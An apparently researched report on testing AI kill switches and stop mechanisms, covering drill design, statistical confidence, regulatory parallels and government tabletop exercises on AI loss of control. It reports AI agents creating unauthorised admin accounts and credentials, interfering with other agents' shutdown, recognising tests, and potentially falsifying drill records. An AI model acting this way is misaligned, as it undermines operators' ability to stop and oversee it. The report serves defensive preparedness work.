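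Such a right could have helped at OpenAI in late May, when a team noticed an agent's unauthorised messages and internet use. Pausing the run could have forced someone senior to look at the evidence weeks before the July outage. But the right alone is not enough, as the passengers at Davis station showed. Employees also need practice using the control and assurance that nobody will punish them for a needless pause made in good faith.

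If an employee's pause lapses after an hour unless a senior person extends it, a pause that starts at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may end before anyone senior is awake, and the dangerous run will resume. If the pause never lapses, one mistaken employee can block an experiment indefinitely. A company could solve both problems by keeping the run paused until a senior person has reviewed it, and paging a second and then a third person if the first doesn't reply. It could also prevent an employee from pausing the same run again without new evidence.

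## How can a stop mechanism be tested before it is needed?

An operator can find out whether its stop mechanism works by holding a drill. Unlike in a discussion exercise, staff in a drill operate the real mechanism and measure the result.

### What to measure

The most obvious measure is time. The operator should record separately how long it took to detect the danger, decide on a stop and halt the system, because a single total doesn't show which step was slow. On 20 September, for example, almost all of OpenAI's delay came after the alert, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped.

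The operator also needs to know what share of the running copies stopped. The count must come from a source other than the stop tool, such as billing records or chip activity, because the tool will report complete success even if it has no record of a copy that is still running. In July, OpenAI's staff missed a running version of their model.

Some credentials may still work after the agents have been stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, according to OpenAI's technical report. They deleted one such account more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the evaluation. Agents had also obtained access tokens valid for a year, and ending an agent's process does not revoke such a token. Testers should therefore try every credential that the agents held after a drill ends.

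The last two measures are the damage to services that depend on the system and the time needed to restore them. Bengio and colleagues include reversing an agent's actions in their principle of interruptibility, and assign this to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs. A drill can test reversal by having a dummy agent change some records and counting how many the staff restore correctly.

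### Surprises, absences and broken channels

An unannounced drill gives a better idea of how staff would perform at night or on a holiday than a scheduled one, for which they are rested and waiting. A few controllers have to know about the drill in advance so that they can end it if it goes wrong or if a real emergency begins.

A planted alert tests the people who check the evidence. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An AI company could plant a fabricated record of an agent attacking a server. But if it plants four severe alerts a year and receives one real alert, 80 per cent of the alerts are drills, and staff may assume that the next one is too. The company should therefore wait until staff have completed the stop before revealing that the alert was planted, and should count the stop as a success.

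Detection tests need to be repeated. For 12 of the 40 simulated attacks in Anthropic's tests, the monitoring caught the attack in some trials and missed it in others, according to figures reported by Axios. Running each attack only once could therefore have made the monitoring look much better or worse than it was.

Drills should also remove someone or something that the plan relies on. In 2012, Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's disaster tests, described a drill that simulated a long power cut at a data centre. Staff had to buy a lot of diesel without the managers who normally approved the spending. The company had an emergency procedure for this, but the staff didn't know where to find it, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

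The same method works for equipment. OpenAI could cut a few harmless jobs off from Control Room, its tool for stopping research jobs, and see whether they stop, as they should if the tool fails closed.

Other agents can also affect a stop. Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested 17 AI models to see whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. This happened in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent in control experiments. The figures come from experiments, so they don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. But they are a good reason to test what happens when an operator stops one agent in an isolated environment while its partners keep running.

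### A drill for a hosted agent service

A hypothetical company hosts AI agents for other businesses. As in the earlier examples, it has 60 minutes before irreversible harm occurs and aims to complete and confirm a stop within 40.

For the drill, the controllers set up a test customer with 200 harmless programs that imitate agents and ignore every request to stop. The company's ordinary list shows 190 of them. Programs that were already running started the other ten, which are not on any list. Together, the 200 programs hold 30 keys. The drill begins at 2:40 a.m., with the staff chat switched off and the incident lead told not to answer.

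| Part | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One program tries a forged key at minute 0 and another at minute 3. | An alert arrives and all 200 programs drop to half speed by minute 5. |
| Decider | The alert goes to the absent lead, and staff have to reach a deputy by phone. | The deputy orders the stop by minute 15. If a backup program has to do it, the staff fail this part. |
| Action | Responders revoke keys, cancel scheduled jobs and end the programs. | All 200 stop. No real customer loses service, and the test customer's software switches to its fallback. |
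| Deadline | The clock runs from the first forged key. | The last program stops by minute 30, and confirmation is complete by minute 40. |
| Proof of completion | A second team with the full list tries all 30 keys and watches network and billing records for ten minutes. | No key works, and no program or job is running. |
| Condition for restart | A manager asks for the service back before anyone has explained the cause. | Staff refuse. Once someone other than the deputy approves the repair, they restore the service within two hours, with new keys and correct records. |

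The company should judge each part separately. Responders who stop 190 of the 200 programs would score 95 per cent overall, but the ten they missed are probably the ones that were on no list, and those copies would matter most in a real loss of control.

The programs in this drill are simple scripts, so it tests only the forced stop and not whether AI agents obey requests.

### How many clean drills are enough?

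Suppose a stop mechanism fails with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that it passes *n* drills in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large*

After 20 drills without a failure, the upper bound on the mechanism's failure rate is about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but a mechanism that fails 14 per cent of the time would still pass all 20 drills about one time in 20.

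| Clean drills in a row | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Time needed at four drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 months |
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 59 | 5% | about 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | about 75 years |

If one of 20 drills fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 22 per cent, and it then takes about 473 drills in total, with no further failures, to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. Stopping 1,000 copies in one drill doesn't count as 1,000 drills, because the copies may all depend on the same command.

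A company can't wait 75 years, but it can test the parts of the mechanism much more often than the whole. If a stop depends on an alarm, a paging system, a tool that revokes keys and a command that ends inference, the company can test each one automatically every hour, using a test phone and dummy agents. After about 440 clean tests of each, which take less than three weeks, it can be 95 per cent confident that every part fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and therefore that the chance of at least one failing is below 4 per cent. Showing a failure rate below 4 per cent with the same confidence by testing the whole mechanism would take 74 clean drills, or more than 18 years of quarterly ones.

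Testing each part separately leaves out the staff and the connections between the parts. For instance, testing the pager would not have prevented the confusion among OpenAI's staff on 20 September. A reasonable programme therefore tests the technical parts daily or hourly and the whole mechanism a few times a year.

These calculations also assume that the system stays the same. If a company replaces its agent software every three months, quarterly drills test each version only once, and one successful drill leaves the upper bound at 95 per cent. Earlier results still apply to parts that have not changed, such as the pager. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to create a security gap over days or weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, it began adding automated programs that regularly check whether its controls work.

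### Fields where tests are compulsory

Under long-standing US rules, nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise every two years, and federal evaluators watch it. The plants have to vary the scenarios so that staff can't rely on one memorised response. US guidance from 1980 called for some exercises to be unannounced and some to start at night. Between exercises, plants track how often staff classify an emergency and notify the authorities correctly and on time. If the success rate over two years falls below 90 per cent, the regulator monitors the plant more closely.

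A failure rate near 10 per cent would be unacceptable for a reactor's automatic shutdown system. Plants test it in parts, checking one set of sensors while the others keep protecting the reactor.

European trading firms that use algorithms must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. At least once a year, they must test whether their systems and controls, including this one, can withstand heavy trading. The tests use twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. A firm must also test an algorithm before deploying it or changing it substantially. An AI company could copy both rules. If the most agents it has ever run at once is 20,000, it could test its stop command on 40,000 dummy programs and repeat the test after every major update.

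Machine operators test much more often because the tests take little effort. Makers of industrial machines commonly tell users to press the emergency stop at set intervals and check that the machine stays off until someone resets it. In Britain, an appointed person must test a power press's guards and protection devices before anyone uses it beyond the fourth hour of a working period, and again after anyone changes its tools.

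A compulsory test does little good if nobody has to repair the fault it reveals. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power. The designers knew about the fault but did not correct it. In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, which had the same type of reactor, pressed the emergency shutdown button during a safety test. The rods entered the core, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

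The AI Kill Switch Act, the U.S. House bill, could discourage companies from looking for faults. If a drill reveals a defect, the company has 30 days from then to repair it without penalty, whereas a company that never tests has no deadline. Congress could remove the incentive not to test by making drills compulsory, as the proposed British amendment would. The bill already shields companies' non-public submissions to the government from public-records requests, so a company could report a failed drill without making its weaknesses public.

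California Governor Gavin Newsom's September order calls for continual independent checks that shutdown mechanisms work, according to Financial Express. The order did not itself require companies to install or test a kill switch, but it gave officials and experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Two new state laws could help California find qualified testers. One creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and the other sets up a register and standards for AI auditors, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

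### Has any AI company published a drill?

No AI developer or cloud operator appears to have published the results of a full shutdown drill. Companies may have held drills privately, but outsiders can't tell how long those stops took or how many copies they missed.

The closest public results each cover only one stage. Anthropic's simulated attacks tested detection, and Axios notes that the company has focused more on whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room covers only the action. Neither result includes the time people need to decide.

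Google's disaster tests and similar ones at other cloud companies are useful models for unannounced drills, but they mostly rehearse keeping a service running. Data centre operators likewise test their generators to make sure the computers stay on. An operator could be excellent at keeping systems running without ever having practised a deliberate stop.

### What a drill can disrupt, reveal or miss

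A drill on a test customer disturbs few people, but it can't show what would happen if the company withdrew a model from everyone. A company could learn more by stopping a small share of real traffic, after warning the affected customers and confirming that their fallbacks work. It can also use the emergency command for ordinary work. If researchers end their finished jobs through Control Room, for instance, every cancellation tests that command with almost no extra effort. These tests still reveal little about how the command would work during an attack or an outage.

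Drills can also reveal a company's defences. An attacker who knew which records the testers check could try to falsify them, and so could an AI agent that found the drill plan in the company's files. The company should keep the plan and the raw logs where its agents can't read them. It could still show everything to an independent auditor, and publish how long the stop took, the share of copies stopped and the faults it has repaired.

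An AI system may also recognise a drill and behave better during it. Bengio and colleagues list this ability to recognise tests among the behaviours that now make safety testing difficult. It doesn't affect a forced-stop drill that uses simple scripts, but it can make a test of cooperation much too reassuring. An operator can make such a test harder to recognise by giving its stop requests the same wording and signature as genuine ones and sending them at random times. Even then, a model might comply when a stop would barely affect its task but resist when it would lose something important to the task, so some requests should arrive just before it finishes a long job.

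## What have crisis exercises with officials shown?

A drill can show that a stop mechanism works, but not whether a minister would agree to use it. To explore how officials would decide, governments and research organisations use tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis without operating real equipment. In the exercises on AI held since 2024, participants often couldn't agree on what they were facing, and they lacked ways to stop the dangerous systems without stopping many others.

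### How a tabletop exercise works

A facilitator gives each participant a role, such as health minister or head of security, and describes the start of a crisis. The group discusses what to do within the rules its members would have to follow in a real crisis. The facilitator then adds new information, called an *inject*, which moves the story on and requires more decisions. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Betsy Soehren Jones, who leads exercises for energy companies at the consultancy West Monroe, gives the example of a chief information officer who gets stuck in an elevator.

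Suppose an exercise concerns an AI agent that manages drug orders for 40 hospitals. In the first stage, two hospitals report that the agent has doubled some doses. The group has 20 minutes to decide whether to suspend the agent everywhere, suspend it in those two hospitals, or wait. If it suspends the agent everywhere, the organisers then tell it that pharmacists can't keep up with the orders by hand. If it waits, they tell it that a third hospital has reported the same fault. Without a deadline, the group could keep asking for more information and never have to show how much evidence it would need.

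After an exercise, the participants review their decisions with the organisers. This feedback can take days or weeks to arrive, which makes the exercise less effective, according to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024). Most exercises last a few hours or days. They are much simpler to run than technical simulations on a practice network and also suit people in less technical jobs, as Borchers (2026) notes in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*.

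### The American exercises of 2024 and their playbook

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for such incidents. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises.

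CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It gives AI companies and their customers guidance on voluntarily sharing information about AI-related cybersecurity, and explains what CISA may do with that information. This could help officials learn of an attack sooner, but the playbook is not a guide to stopping an AI system.

Guidance on stopping AI agents came almost two years later. On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. These include running drills and building ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's controls. The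 definition excludes cases where an attacker instructed the agent, but responders will seldom know in the first hour whether that happened.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed tabletop exercises on failures of AI agents. NIST plans a standing group on AI incidents that might run such exercises, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

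### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND has run the largest published series of AI crisis exercises. Its Robot Insurgency scenario comes closest to the emergencies people usually have in mind when they call for a kill switch. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs that began in spring 2025. Participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and had to recommend a response.

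In the first stage, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second stage, set a week later, investigators have established that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

In all four runs, the participants' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If an AI system had gone rogue, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

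They therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face's first measures in July 2026 were of this kind.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could. They had no list of the machines most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also didn't know how much harm a shutdown would do to the public. Many of the robots might be imports, so the government would need the help of foreign manufacturers. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines, and two groups discussed the risks such switches would pose to security and civil rights.

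Fear of further attacks made participants more willing to accept disruption. This fits the earlier formula for deciding when to stop a system, because a stop can prevent more harm if more attacks are coming.

In the second stage, participants looked for ways to attack the agents, from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications needed to coordinate such attacks. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. But the organisers had decided how far the agents would spread, so the exercise is weak evidence about how hard a real outbreak would be to stop.

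### An ambiguous report from an AI laboratory

The Institute for Security and Technology, which later proposed the seven warning indicators for loss of control, ran an exercise with a less clear-cut emergency in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played US bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, as well as foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Later updates added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

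According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the teams struggled to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and work out what the law allowed. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The institute's account is brief and omits what the teams decided, so it supports the claim that such a report would confuse people but gives little evidence of how they would act.

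### Three exercises with European governments

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of the cabinet.

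In this scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure and damaging a firm it regarded as a strategic asset. The government also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks, so it had to trust the developer's account.

In the second stage, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Officials could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but no company could switch off every copy of the new model, so officials' options shifted towards protecting the likely targets.

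The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem for security agencies. Afterwards, they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also wanted their own experts to evaluate models. Finally, they wanted a review of how exposed critical infrastructure was, because without one they couldn't tell what to protect first.

### What recurred and where the groups differed

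The American and European groups ran into similar problems, though the details varied.

| Problem | RAND's American runs | The European exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is happening | Nobody could tell who was behind the attack | Nobody could agree whether it was a crisis |
| Getting others to act | The government needed the companies that make and run the machines | The government relied on information that the developer chose to share |
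| Technical options | No way to shut down only the riskiest machines | Little control over the open-weight model |
| Cost of acting | Unknown harm to the public | Damage to a company the state had backed |

Unclear authority also came up in other RAND exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which a Chinese influence campaign escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to attribute the attacks in time and worried that state and local officials would have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

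The groups differed most in their reluctance to intervene. The Americans wanted to shut machines down, and their main obstacle was that they lacked the means. The Europeans had a company they could put pressure on, but were wary of the political and economic consequences. The difference probably has more to do with the scenarios than with national character. The American players started with 26 deaths and an unknown enemy, whereas the Europeans faced criminals misusing a product their own government had promoted.

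Participants were also divided over international cooperation. All four American groups wanted a way to talk privately with China about a rogue AI system. The Europeans debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Participants in two of the American groups disagreed about the public's role. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared the public would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

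Participants can also disagree about how much time they have. In another RAND scenario, China announces a huge programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Officials will therefore find it hard to use a time budget if they don't first agree on which harm they are trying to prevent.

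None of the American or European participants in RAND's two sets of exercises played the AI developer, so these exercises can't show whether a company would obey an order or argue for most of a day, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have privately worked through scenarios in which an AI system disrupts power, water or banking, and some of this planning concerns how to educate Congress after a major incident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that in July 2026, members and staff of two House committees worked through a crisis over Taiwan with AI-assisted attacks on American ports and railways. The attackers in that exercise used AI as a tool, so nobody had to decide whether to stop an AI system.

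### Planning for many crises at once

A government that prepares for the scenario it has rehearsed may still be unprepared for a different one. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19. The choice of scenarios can also skew a whole programme. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism.

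Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give both examples in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. In August they proposed starting from what a government must be able to do, without first predicting which crisis is most likely. Their method has four steps:

1. *Vary the scenarios along set axes.* For loss of control, these are whether access to the dangerous capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Three axes with two options each give eight combinations. The same procedure covers AI-enabled biological threats, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the use of AI to concentrate power.
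2. *List what a government might have to do.* Each entry pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment.
3. *Rate every entry in every scenario.* Raters judge whether it meets a need, whether a competent government could do it at short notice without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. *Choose a rule for setting priorities.* A cautious government might prefer measures that help in many scenarios without serious side effects. Another might count only those that could end the crisis.

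Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely to end one by itself. In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule. But when the team counted only measures that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a model's deployment had the highest share, at 32 per cent.

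The team judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of them, none of which had a substitute. If a government has a 90 per cent chance of having each of the 12 ready, independently of the others, it has about a 28 per cent chance of having all 12 ready.

These results are very tentative. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and many of the ratings are guesses because no government has ever had to do these things. Rating all 65 capabilities in all 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments even with one rater. Other researchers might choose different axes, although stating them at least lets critics see what is missing. The method doesn't specify triggers, so a government would still have to decide when to act.

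A government could follow two of the team's recommendations without waiting for better data, because they take few resources. It could name the institution that will lead in each type of AI crisis, and check whether its contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators would work in an emergency. Both steps would address the confusion over authority that came up in the exercises.

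### How many countries have plans and exercises?

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The report compares 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August 2026, and counts how many have "relatively stable arrangements" for various tasks.

| Task | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
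| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
| Responding to incidents, coordinating emergencies, restoring systems and reviewing what happened | About 40 per cent |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment | 5 of 24 |

More countries can watch for danger than can respond to it, but the figures are only a rough guide. Each category combines several tasks, so the table doesn't show how many of the seven countries have held a joint AI exercise. The comparison covers arrangements that governments have made public, so it may miss confidential plans, and it doesn't measure how well any arrangement works. The sample wasn't meant to represent the world, and 13 of the 24 countries have high incomes.

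The report suggests learning from public health. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, a simulated disease outbreak in which several countries practised sharing information and mobilising staff.

### How much can a tabletop exercise prove?

Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 seats in RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. Eleven of the 17 officials were in one group, so the other three groups are mostly evidence of how analysts think officials should behave. The three European exercises are stronger in this respect because senior officials took part in each.

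The number of groups is also small. All four American groups wanted a way to shut down selected machines, but by the calculation used for drills in the previous section, up to 53 per cent of similar groups could still not want one, at 95 per cent confidence. The calculation also assumes that the groups were picked at random, but RAND invited people partly for their interest in AI.

Scenario writers also shape what participants can conclude. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large. Philanthropists concerned about AI risk helped fund RAND's work, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. RAND's analysts also decided which needs the discussion implied, including some that no participant had stated. Repeating exercises written by the same organisation doesn't remove these biases. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On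 Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, so it has more variety, but it still lacks independent authors.

Tabletop exercises may make people look more willing to stop a system than they would be in a real crisis, because their decisions have no real consequences. A participant who recommends shutting down a city's robots doesn't face angry companies the next morning. Exercises also provide little evidence of how quickly officials would act, because the organisers decide how long each stage lasts. RAND's players had a simulated week between stages and only had to advise the president, whereas the invented company with 60 minutes before irreversible harm would need an order within the first half-hour.

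There is little proof that people who do well in an exercise also do well in a crisis, and none of these reports on AI exercises tests whether they do. The events of summer 2026 offer a partial check. Hugging Face probably detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so RAND's players were right to worry about slow attribution. But Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, which suggests the players may have overestimated how much a first response depends on attribution.

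RAND's Rich Girven, describing 52 runs of nine scenarios, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Exercises, in his view, should identify the decisions, capabilities and plans that a crisis might require. This is a good defence of some findings. If officials in an exercise ask for a list of vulnerable machines and nobody has one, that gap is real even if the scenario is unlikely.

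The priorities that come out of an exercise are harder to defend. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five playbooks that participants wanted, but the participants didn't have to pay for any of them or give up one to get another. Wanting a capability also doesn't show that it would have helped. RAND plans to test whether some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, would help by rerunning the scenario with them in place.

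Organisers could go further by choosing at random which groups get a playbook with agreed thresholds, for example ten out of twenty. They would fix the measures of success beforehand, as the incident-response company CYGNVS recommends in a paper that Hurley cites. They could then compare how many groups with and without the playbook order a stop before the simulated harm becomes irreversible, and how many stop a system that turns out to be harmless.
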